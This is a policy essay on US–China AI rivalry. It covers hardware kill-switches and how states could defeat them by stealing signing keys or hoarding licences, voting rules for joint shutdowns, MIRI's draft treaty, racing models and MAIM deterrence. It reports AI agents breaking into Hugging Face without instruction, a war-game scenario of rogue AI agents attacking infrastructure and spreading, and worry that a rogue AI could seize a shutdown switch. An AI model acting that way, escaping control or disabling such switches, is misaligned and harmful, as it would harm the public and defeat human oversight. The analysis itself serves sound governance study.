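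Identifying who carried out an attack can take decades. In July 1916 German agents blew up a munitions depot at Black Tom in New York harbour. Investigators at first suspected an accident, and an international commission did not hold Germany responsible until 1939, long after the United States had fought Germany in the First World War. Digital evidence may be quicker to collect, but attackers can fake it.

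A cyberattack may also be the work of AI agents acting on their own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were built on OpenAI's models, but nobody at OpenAI had told them to do it. If similar agents damaged a Chinese training run, Beijing would find traces of American software and might reasonably suspect the American government. In RAND's tests, one AI model built on a different model's progress in attacking a system, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* warns that this could make attacks harder to trace.

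*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran in 2025. In each of four two-hour sessions, a different group played senior officials advising the US president. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, robots, drones, and power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

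The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. They saw that they could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, so acting on a wrong guess about the attacker would have ruled out the response they needed.

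Despite their uncertainty, players who feared further attacks leaned towards more aggressive action, even if it was itself disruptive. This is worrying because a government that has just lost a training run to an unknown cause would also fear losing the next one.

The exercise was small and entirely American. Of its 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. It also began with deaths in a major city, whereas sabotage of an AI project might kill nobody and leave more time to think. People may also recommend actions in a two-hour game that they would not take in office. But the players found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They also wanted the government to be able to analyse unfamiliar AI systems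 quickly, but doubted it could do so without help from the companies that build them.

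## Joint disruption: shared off-switches and agreed enforcement

If two states have agreed in advance how to shut down a dangerous project, the owner of a stopped data centre knows who stopped it and under what rule. That removes much of the guesswork that troubled the players in RAND's exercise. Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned joint off-switches but did not specify how to design them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "Off Switch" to mean the technology, laws and institutions that a legitimate authority would need to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course of AI. They want governments to build the switch now, even if nobody can yet agree on when to use it. It would have several levels, so that a government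 could stop one kind of AI work without stopping all of it. Barnett and Scher leave open who should control the switch, and they worry that someone might seize it or that a rogue AI might use it to shut down other systems.

A joint switch could take at least four forms.

| Form | Who holds the keys | What triggers a shutdown | How a state could cheat or seize control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that need a licence | The states that sign the licences | Too few states renew | Use older chips that need no licence, or steal the signing keys |
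| Data centres abroad | The host country | A breach, or withdrawal from the agreement | Copy the models home; the host could keep the site |
| An international body that controls compute | The body and its members | A vote | Build a secret cluster, or take over the body's leadership |
| A treaty that authorises sanctions or force | A council, or each signatory | Evidence of a breach | Veto the finding, or accuse a rival falsely |

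### Chips that need a licence

An ordinary off-switch works by sending the chip a signal, which fails if the owner has disconnected the chip from the internet. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless the chip keeps receiving permission to run.

Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling something the chip needs to work, such as part of its arithmetic or data routing. When the chip starts up, each block has an allowance of zero operations. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the key-holders. If they approve, they sign the number with a secret key and send it back as a licence. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, that part of the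 chip stops. An old licence cannot be reused because each request uses a new random number.

Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the working circuits beside them. But the design is mainly meant to defeat a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend. Petrie treats a state that openly tries to unlock its own chips as a more ambitious threat, and this threat matters most for a treaty between the United States and China.

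Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, so that a broken connection does not shut down a data centre. But a refusal would then take effect only when the existing allowance ran out. If an intelligence recursion had sped up research tenfold, a week's allowance would be enough for ten weeks of progress at the old pace. A state planning to cheat could also try to save up a large allowance first, so the key-holders would have to watch for unusual requests.

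*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a partial shutdown, in which chips could continue at reduced capacity after a licence expired. This might keep a hospital's software running while making a large training run impractical. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a central authority that would grant or refuse licence renewals according to the current level of risk. This would let governments pause AI development even after companies had installed the chips.

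The signing keys would be an obvious target. Petrie warns that a thief could issue unlimited licences, and that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Splitting the keys among several independent parties makes theft harder, and keeping backups in different places protects against destruction.

All of this is still at the design stage. Ansari places enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms, and the chips in today's data centres have no such blocks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, hope that after a few years of research, engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if states were already tracking them. Ansari argues that the hardware can be breakable as long as inspectors can see that someone has broken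 it. That seems a sensible standard for a treaty, though an owner willing to be caught could still disable the switch.

### Why a switch held by one side looks like a weapon

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator referred to calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips. It also cited American AI experts as saying that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely.

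Nvidia denied that its H20 chip contained a hidden switch. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should never have them, because hackers could exploit them. In the following weeks, Chinese officials nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20. No public evidence shows that the chip contained such a switch, and Beijing had another reason to discourage sales, since it wants companies to use Chinese chips.

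In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster announced plans for a bill that would track exported chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper export licence. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act the same month. As introduced, it required advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported, and it required officials to study further security features. It didn't require a remote off-switch, but a Chinese buyer could reasonably wonder whether the study would recommend one.

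If only the United States controlled a remote switch, it could shut down computing at Chinese banks and laboratories during a crisis over Taiwan. The same circuits could serve as a joint switch if both countries held keys, so the hardware alone would not reassure China. China would also need to be sure that the United States had not kept a secret key.

To catch hidden changes, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. For a joint switch, Chinese engineers would presumably have to do this to Nvidia's chips and American engineers to Huawei's. Each company would then show its most valuable designs to a competitor's government. The same conflict between proof and secrecy makes inspections difficult.

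### Data centres on someone else's ground

Scher and colleagues mention a cruder option that needs no new chips. States could move important data centres to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the agreement. In a loose precedent, Iran shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia under the 2015 nuclear agreement.

Uranium can sit in a store, however, whereas a data centre's owner wants to use it every day. The owner would have to trust the host not to spy on its models or threaten to cut the power in an unrelated dispute. The host would need the trust of both superpowers and a lot of spare electricity. The Gulf states have the energy, but the Iranian strikes of March 2026 showed that a host may be drawn into a war. An owner that broke the agreement could copy its models home before the shutdown, though it would still need chips there to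 run them.

The two rivals could also host some of each other's data centres, so that either could respond to a breach of their agreement by switching off the other's machines. But the switch is supposed to stop each side's most secret work, which neither would be likely to put in a data centre hosted by its rival.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. A remote location doesn't give the rival an agreed right to attack, so by itself it helps only with unilateral sabotage.

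### One key or two?

Barnett and Scher list how to balance false alarms against missed dangers as an open question. The balance depends heavily on the voting rule, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two states are watching a project. Each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly voting to shut it down if it is harmless, and a 20 per cent chance of missing the danger if it is dangerous. Their mistakes are independent. The last row adds a third state with the same error rates.

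| Rule | Harmless project shut down | Real danger missed |
|---|---|---|
| One state decides alone | 5% | 20% |
| Either of two can act | 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% | 0.2² = 4% |
| Both must agree | 0.05² = 0.25% | 1 − 0.8² = 36% |
| Any two of three can act | about 0.7% | about 10% |

The choice between the two-state rules depends on how bad each mistake is. Imagine 1,000 projects, ten of them dangerous. If either state can act alone, they will on average miss 0.4 dangerous projects and wrongly stop about 97 harmless ones. If both must agree, they will miss 3.6 and wrongly stop between two and three. Letting either state act therefore catches about three more dangerous projects but wrongly stops 94 more harmless ones, so it is the better rule only if missing a dangerous project is more than about 29 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would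 easily accept the extra shutdowns, while someone who sees AI as an ordinary industry would not. If 100 of the 1,000 projects were dangerous, the ratio would fall to less than three.

These figures assume that states vote honestly, but a government is unlikely to vote to stop its own secret bid for dominance. If both states must agree, that government can always block a shutdown of its project, so the chance of a miss rises from 36 to 100 per cent. If either state can act alone, the government's rival can stop the project whenever a delay would be convenient.

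A third state makes both kinds of abuse harder, provided neither rival can bribe or bully it. But if the accused state always votes no, both of the others must vote yes, and the chance of missing a danger is back to 36 per cent. Excluding the accused from the vote doesn't lower that chance, though it removes the pretence that its vote is impartial.

States stop a licensed chip by withholding their signatures, so requiring more signatures makes the chip easier to stop. If a chip needs signatures from *k* of *n* states to keep running, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop it. If it needs both an American and a Chinese signature, either country can switch it off. Negotiators who demanded both signatures for safety could end up with the rule that produces the most false shutdowns.

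### An international body that controls the compute

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal that builds on MAIM, would put most of the world's advanced chips under a new International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The organisation would keep the chips at a few secure sites, develop AI there and give member states access for approved uses. It would initially have a strong executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries set up in the 1950s to pool control of their coal and steel industries.

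The organisation could scale penalties to the severity of the violation. A member would lose access to the most advanced models for a minor violation, to all advanced models for a more serious one, and to computing in general for the most serious. Harsher penalties would need broader support.

Member states would also have a remote off-switch that did not depend on the organisation. Roughly 30 per cent of them would have to act together to use it, although the proposal leaves the exact figure open. The threshold is low so that a group of states could not shield a dangerous project by refusing to vote. As a last resort, a state with the means could bomb a site, which is partly why the organisation would build its sites far from cities.

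With ten members, three votes would be enough to stop a project. Using the example's invented error rates, the members would wrongly stop a harmless project about 1.2 per cent of the time and miss a real danger less than 0.01 per cent of the time. These figures are far better than those for any two-state rule, but they are unrealistically low because ten governments would probably rely on the same few intelligence services and make the same mistakes. Three allies might also vote together to hold back a rival.

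A bigger objection is that whoever captured the organisation would control most of the world's AI. The strategy would limit what the organisation could do with its own models, and the members' separate switches and weapons are meant as a final check. These safeguards may be enough against a corrupt official, but they seem less likely to work against an organisation that already has much better AI than any of its members.

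The United States would also have to give up its biggest advantage, its lead in compute. Under the strategy, European countries could try to overcome US resistance by announcing in advance which AI developments would lead them to intervene, starting with mild measures and escalating if necessary. If Washington joined under that pressure, its consent would be as fragile as that of a state that accepts inspectors to avoid an attack.

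### What the MIRI treaty would allow

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI would leave most large data centres in place and privately owned, but restrict their use. States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared and monitored site. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would oversee the technical body that ran the system.

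The draft uses two opposite voting rules. Before a run above the lower limit can begin, inspectors from both countries must approve it in writing, so either country can stop it. Once the run is under way, the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities, but either country can veto the order. A run would therefore be easier to prevent than to interrupt. The draft also allows for remote switches in the chips, which the council could use if it could not verify compliance. Both countries would have to agree to this, since the council acts by consensus.

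An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. But the consensus rule would presumably let the United States or China block any finding against itself.

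Under Article XII, any party with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project could take Protective Actions on its own, without waiting for the council. It should normally try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but it could skip them in an emergency. Its actions would have to be proportionate, and it would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

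The council would review the action afterwards. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could presumably veto any criticism. In *Article XII*, a version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's leaders, the council would also have to report to a conference of all the parties, which would at least give smaller countries a hearing.

Scher and colleagues defend writing the use of force into the treaty. Similar agreements usually leave it implicit, but Scher and colleagues argue that stating it openly would strengthen deterrence and let the parties set limits on it. Those limits may be useful for cyber sabotage, but a nuclear power seems much less likely to keep a promise not to retaliate while missiles are hitting its data centres.

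A state leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters, and other states could still attack it if it began a forbidden project. For countries worried that this would not be enough, Scher and colleagues suggest "mutual killswitches" that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. They left these out of the main text to keep the deterrent measures to a minimum. They acknowledge that no government has the political will to adopt the agreement today.

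Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had made the case for force more bluntly in TIME magazine in March 2023. He wanted an international moratorium on training the most advanced AI, and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a line that *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) quotes. His example was a country outside the agreement. He considered war between nations less frightening than a violation of the moratorium. Some readers took this as a call for violence, and Yudkowsky replied that he meant lawful force by governments, not attacks by individuals.

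### Is a strike authorised by treaty still joint?

The rogue data centre in Yudkowsky's example is in a country that never signed, so a strike on it would be unilateral. Protective Actions against states outside the MIRI agreement would also be unilateral.

A strike on a country that has signed the MIRI agreement, however, would count as joint disruption. Suppose that Brazil joined and secretly began a forbidden training run, and that the council found a breach and recommended force. Brazil would object to the strike, but it would have accepted in advance both the rule and the council's authority to judge breaches. The strike would still be a harsh kind of joint disruption, since Brazil would have no seat on the council.

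Suppose that China signed and the United States bombed a Chinese data centre because it believed it had credible evidence of a breach. China would have agreed to the rule here too, but the United States alone would have decided that the evidence was good enough, and China might not see that evidence until after the strike, too late to correct a mistake. This is better described as unilateral disruption with advance permission. Even against a signatory, a strike is joint only if someone other than the attacker decides that a breach has occurred.

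Cyprus shows what can happen without an independent judge. In 1960 it signed a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey act, separately if they could not agree on a common response, but only to restore its constitutional order. Turkey cited this treaty when it invaded in July 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek military government, yet Turkish troops occupied more than a third of the island and are still there. Cyprus has always denied that it authorised an invasion by signing. The MIRI draft forbids permanent occupation, but a state willing to misuse the right to attack may also ignore the limits on it.

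If the United States or China were the unwilling signatory, a strike on it could hardly ever be joint, because each country could veto the council's decision. Refusing to renew a chip's licence, by contrast, would not require a military attack across a border, and each country would have installed the chips knowing that the other could refuse. The owner might still be furious, but it would have time to argue about the evidence before any fighting began.

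## Does knowing more about a rival calm the race?

People who propose watching a rival's AI programme, whether by spying or by agreement, usually assume that governments act more sensibly when they know more. Sarah Kreps and colleagues rely on this assumption when they argue that a more visible race would cause fewer false alarms. Formal models of technology races support it only in part. In some of them, two rivals who learn exactly where they stand take bigger risks than rivals who are guessing.

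### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Its safety, s, runs from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

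Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader wins with safety s, the follower can expect (1 − e)s. The follower could win instead by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, but winning would then be worth only about s − Δ. It would rather lose as long as

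(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ ÷ e), or to complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Losing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the follower, and overtaking would be worth no more. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower could win with a safety of nearly 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing. The leader therefore can't be any more careful without giving the follower a reason to overtake, even though both teams would be better off with a more careful leader.

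Now suppose that each team knows only its own capability. With the same enmity and a μ of 1, a team with a capability of 0.9 would choose a safety of 0.6, so if it won, the chance of disaster would be 40 per cent. If the teams then revealed their capabilities to each other and the rival's was 0.2, the leader could choose full safety, and the chance of disaster would fall to zero. If the rival's was 0.8, the chance would double to 80 per cent.

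Averaging over all possible pairs of teams gives the overall chance of disaster. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams. "No information" means that teams do not know even their own capability.

| Enmity | μ | No information | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
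| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A higher μ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Total ignorance is always safest, since a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has little idea whether a small gamble would change the result. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to total ignorance in 2013, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Such ignorance is hardly possible now that developers compare their models on public tests.

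The useful comparison is therefore between the last two columns, and neither is always safer. Public knowledge helps when enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot. It does harm when skill matters more, because most of the remaining danger then comes from close races, and rivals take risks when they can see that a race is close.

More competitors also make a public race more dangerous, because the top two teams in a large group are likely to be close together. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent. This matters when each country has several companies in the race.

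The model leaves out a lot, including negotiation between teams. It assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome and that every precaution slows a team down, although some safety work also makes a product more useful. But it does show that rivals can become less careful when they learn the truth about each other.

### When luck matters

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one state's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

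1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead turns into victory. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 2, a 73 per cent chance when m is 10, and a 99 per cent chance when m is 50.

Luck makes states more careful, because they gain less by giving up safety for a lead that may not matter. It also affects whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. The difference can be small. Without luck, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the chance of disaster at about 49 per cent under both public and private knowledge.

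The switch happens because the two kinds of race are dangerous for different reasons. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close rivals. As luck becomes more important, cutting corners soon stops benefiting them, and both quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak states that suspect they are behind and gamble. Their gambling falls much less as luck becomes more important.

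Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the atomic bomb as an example of a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. Once American officials could forecast when the bomb would be ready, they spent heavily and continued despite safety worries. On this reasoning, openness is most useful early in a race and most dangerous near the end, when governments will most want to know what their rivals are doing.

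The Cold War missile race shows how guessing at a rival's strength can speed up an arms race. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the United States would think it was hopelessly behind and give way. American officials did think they were behind, but they responded by building missiles quickly. When they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

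That is good evidence that a false belief can start an arms race, but weaker evidence that learning the truth can stop one. By the same account, the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, four years after it learned that it was far ahead. By then the programme had money and supporters, which the model leaves out.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as their example of a close race in public. President Eisenhower gave America's satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet launch in October 1957, and the first American satellite followed four months later. Their example of a hidden programme is South Africa, which secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. The researchers chose both cases to match their model's predictions, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it. South Africa's neighbours might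 not have been able to race even if they had known about the weapons.

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the basic model so that both states' precautions affect the risk of disaster. This fits AI better, because the losing country's AI could also cause a disaster, for example if it escaped control during testing. In the extended model, both states take fewer precautions, because part of the benefit of being careful goes to the rival.

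### Does better intelligence prevent wars?

Information can affect the risk of a preventive attack quite differently from the risk of an accident. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model a state that is deciding whether to arm and a rival that would rather attack than let it finish. If the rival can see everything, the state doesn't start arming because it knows that it would be attacked, and peace results.

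If a state can arm in secret, it may hope to surprise its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack on ambiguous evidence, sometimes hitting a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. They also conclude that more effective preventive attacks are more likely to hit states that are not arming.

A frightened government might need very little evidence. In the earlier bargaining example, war today was worth 50 to the declining state and a peaceful split 60, while waiting for the rival's breakthrough left it with almost nothing. If p is the chance that the rival is secretly arming, waiting is worth about 60 × (1 − p). Attacking is better when

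50 > 60 × (1 − p), or p > 1/6

So this government would attack if it thought there was more than a 17 per cent chance of secret arming, even if the rival was probably innocent.

Suppose the government now gets an intelligence service that, as in the earlier discussion of false alarms, detects 80 per cent of real programmes and wrongly reports 10 per cent of harmless rivals as having one. The effect depends on what the government believed beforehand.

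| Belief that the rival is arming | Without the service | With the service | Mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never attacks | Attacks in 17 cases out of 100 | Rise from 0 to 9 |
| 30% | Always attacks | Attacks in 31 cases out of 100 | Fall from 70 to 7 |

The intelligence service makes peace more likely when the more suspicious government uses it. That government was already preparing to attack, but when it receives no warnings, its estimate of the danger falls to about 9 per cent and it can wait. The same service leads the more trusting government to launch attacks it would not otherwise have launched, and more than half of them are mistakes.

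These figures treat the rival's behaviour as fixed, but a state that expects to be caught may decide not to arm, as Debs and Monteiro argue. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) is less reassuring. It models a nuclear programme that advances over time, partly by luck, while another state watches it imperfectly. Without a deal, the watching state attacks only when a weapon seems imminent. It may wait too long and be surprised by a finished bomb, or attack a programme that is less advanced than it thought.

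Better monitoring can encourage a state to start a programme, probably because a rival that trusts its intelligence can tolerate the early stages, which makes them safer for the builder. Bas and Coe find that the progress of real nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most dealings between states that sought the bomb and states that might have attacked them. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* concludes that governments should judge a measure separately for each potential builder, because the same measure may discourage some and encourage others.

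Better intelligence about a rival can prevent a war or only change its timing, depending on what the watching state doesn't know. If it doesn't know whether the rival has a dangerous programme, and there is none, good intelligence can save an innocent state from attack. If it already knows about the programme and has decided never to let the rival finish it, better intelligence mainly helps it judge how long it can wait before attacking. The delay still has some value because it leaves time for a deal.

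An AI programme might not allow that delay if, as Jason Ross Arnold fears, the decisive advance comes too quickly for a watcher to react. The nuclear model also has a clear end to the danger, since Bas and Coe prove that the two sides settle without war once the builder has the bomb. But AI keeps improving after any milestone, so a rival might always see another breakthrough to prevent.

### What spy satellites did

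There is some evidence that watching rivals can help prevent conflict. The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke compared countries' access to reconnaissance satellites with records of military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. Countries with access were significantly less likely to suffer a major attack. They write in an article for the Lowy Institute that the result held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

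Their explanation is that satellites make surprise difficult. An army preparing a large invasion has to gather vehicles and troops in the open, and the attacker knows its target can see them. Unlike most methods of spying, satellites work even when everyone knows about them. A country that discovers a hacker can close the gap in its network, but it can't easily hide a tank division from a satellite. Each side therefore knows roughly what the other knows, and they can bargain on that basis.

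It is hard to be sure that the satellites themselves reduced the risk of attack, because for much of the period only a few countries had them, and the earliest owners, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, also had nuclear weapons. Adjusting statistically for national power may not remove everything that makes such countries unattractive targets. The data also include only about ten years in which good commercial imagery was available, though a limited test suggested that this imagery reduced the risk of attack too.

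Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is an awkward case for the theory, because it went ahead without the advantage of surprise. Shortly before it, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that satellites had exposed the Russian build-up and that the size of an invasion without surprise might give Vladimir Putin pause. They also noted that satellites could show what Russia was doing but not why, and analysts still disagreed about Putin's motives in the weeks before the invasion. After it began, Gartzke and Early emphasised a different benefit of satellites, that Ukrainian soldiers could see where Russia was preparing to strike. One war doesn't refute a pattern found over 60 years, but it shows that a determined attacker may accept being seen.

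The study's findings are also easy to overextend to AI. It tests whether countries with satellites are less likely to be attacked, not whether they are less likely to attack others or whether the countries they watch slow down their weapons programmes. And an AI breakthrough has no visible sign comparable to tanks at the border. Beijing could use satellites to detect American bombers preparing to hit a data centre much more easily than to detect that the data centre was running an intelligence recursion.

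### What if each side could see the other's choices?

The racing models concern knowledge of a rival's capability, but a government might instead learn whether its rival has chosen to be careful. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), offers a simple model of that choice. Two countries each choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one, without seeing the other's choice. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. If only one is careful, its chance of being first falls from one half to x.

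Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. Each country can then expect the following.

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 60 | 40 − c |
| Country accelerates | 80 − c | 60 − c |

If c is 10, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if the rival is careful, and 50 instead of 30 if the rival accelerates. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both were careful. A perfect view of the rival's laboratories would not help, because it would not change either country's choice.

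If c is 30, each country wants to do whatever the other does. Against a careful rival, being careful is worth 60 and accelerating is worth 50. Against an accelerating rival, being careful is worth 10 and accelerating is worth 30. Each might therefore accelerate because it fears that the other will. Being able to see what the other is doing could solve this problem, since one country could hold back first, and the other would see this and follow. This situation arises when c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 20 in this example.

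Information about a rival's choices helps most when both governments already believe that racing is more dangerous than losing. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two see the risks the same way. If Washington rated the danger at 30 and Beijing rated it at 10, Beijing would accelerate, and seeing this would give Washington a reason to accelerate too.

Observation becomes more useful if the countries choose repeatedly, because each can punish the other for breaking a truce. If c is again 10, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in every round before AGI arrives, each country earns 5 if both are careful and 3 if both accelerate, while a country that breaks the truce earns 6 in that round. After a breach, both accelerate in every later round. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, keeping the truce is worth 105 and breaking it is worth 82. If the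 chance is 80 per cent, keeping it is worth 61 and breaking it is worth 67.

A truce that holds while AGI is distant could therefore collapse as AGI gets close, even if both sides monitor each other perfectly. The example also assumes that each side detects a breach by the next round. If detection took several rounds, a cheater would benefit for longer, so slow inspection might be little better than none when progress is fast.

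*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, is more pessimistic. In its simplest game, America and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. In Root's analysis, adding repeated play, AGI-based weapons or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. The two RAND papers differ on the effect of repeated play, but in both, a strong enough fear of a common disaster makes restraint easier, and better surveillance can't create that fear by itself.

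### Who is ahead, by how much, and who knows it

A large lead reduces the danger of careless racing but increases the danger of an attack. In the racing model, a follower that knows it is far behind gives up, so the leader can be careful. But a country that expects its rival to gain a permanent lead also has the strongest reason to attack. News of a large American lead might therefore make American companies more careful while giving Beijing more reason to attack.

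Beijing's response would depend heavily on whether it thought it could tolerate losing. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.4 if enmity is 1. James Fearon thinks the Chinese government could trust its nuclear weapons to protect it. If it did, it would have less to fear from the news.

The missile race also shows the risk of telling a rival that it is behind. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly explained how much stronger American nuclear forces were than Soviet ones. The following year Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. He also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, so the speech can't be the whole explanation, but it had exposed his bluff, and the missiles were a quick way to narrow the gap.

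In a close race, the exact gap is the most dangerous thing to reveal. The follower's strength and hostility also matter. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*'s model, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* considers a trade where the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for being first is large, this trade works only for some sizes of gap. The two governments would need a rough idea of the gap to know whether the deal could work, but published indexes of American and Chinese AI differ on its size.

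It also matters whether both sides know the same thing. Suppose Chinese spies discover that America is being careful in the RAND example with a cost of 30. China would like to be careful too. But if America doesn't know what the spies found, it may still expect China to accelerate, and so accelerate first. Both governments have to know about the discovery, and each has to know that the other knows. Secret intelligence rarely meets these conditions, because revealing it can expose the source.

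Sharing information can also backfire if only reassuring results are announced. Suppose the two countries asked a neutral body to compare their AI and to announce the result only if the gap was wide enough to calm them. If the body announced nothing, both would conclude that the race was close, which is the news they had hoped to avoid. They could avoid this problem by asking the body to check only whether each was keeping to an agreed pace, and to report every time. These reports would reveal much less about who was winning, and they would give each government the information it needs to hold back if the other does.

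## Deterrence from spying and sabotage alone

A neutral body could report on each country's pace only if Washington and Beijing agreed to let it in. Hendrycks and colleagues think the two countries can restrain each other without such an agreement, because each can already spy on the other's AI projects and sabotage them. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), think the superpowers are already in it, and want governments to recognise it and keep it stable.

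### The case for MAIM

If the United States tried to build superintelligence on its own, it might lose control of the AI, which would endanger China along with everyone else, or keep control, which would leave China at the mercy of a far stronger rival. China would therefore have a reason to stop the project without working out which outcome was more likely. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

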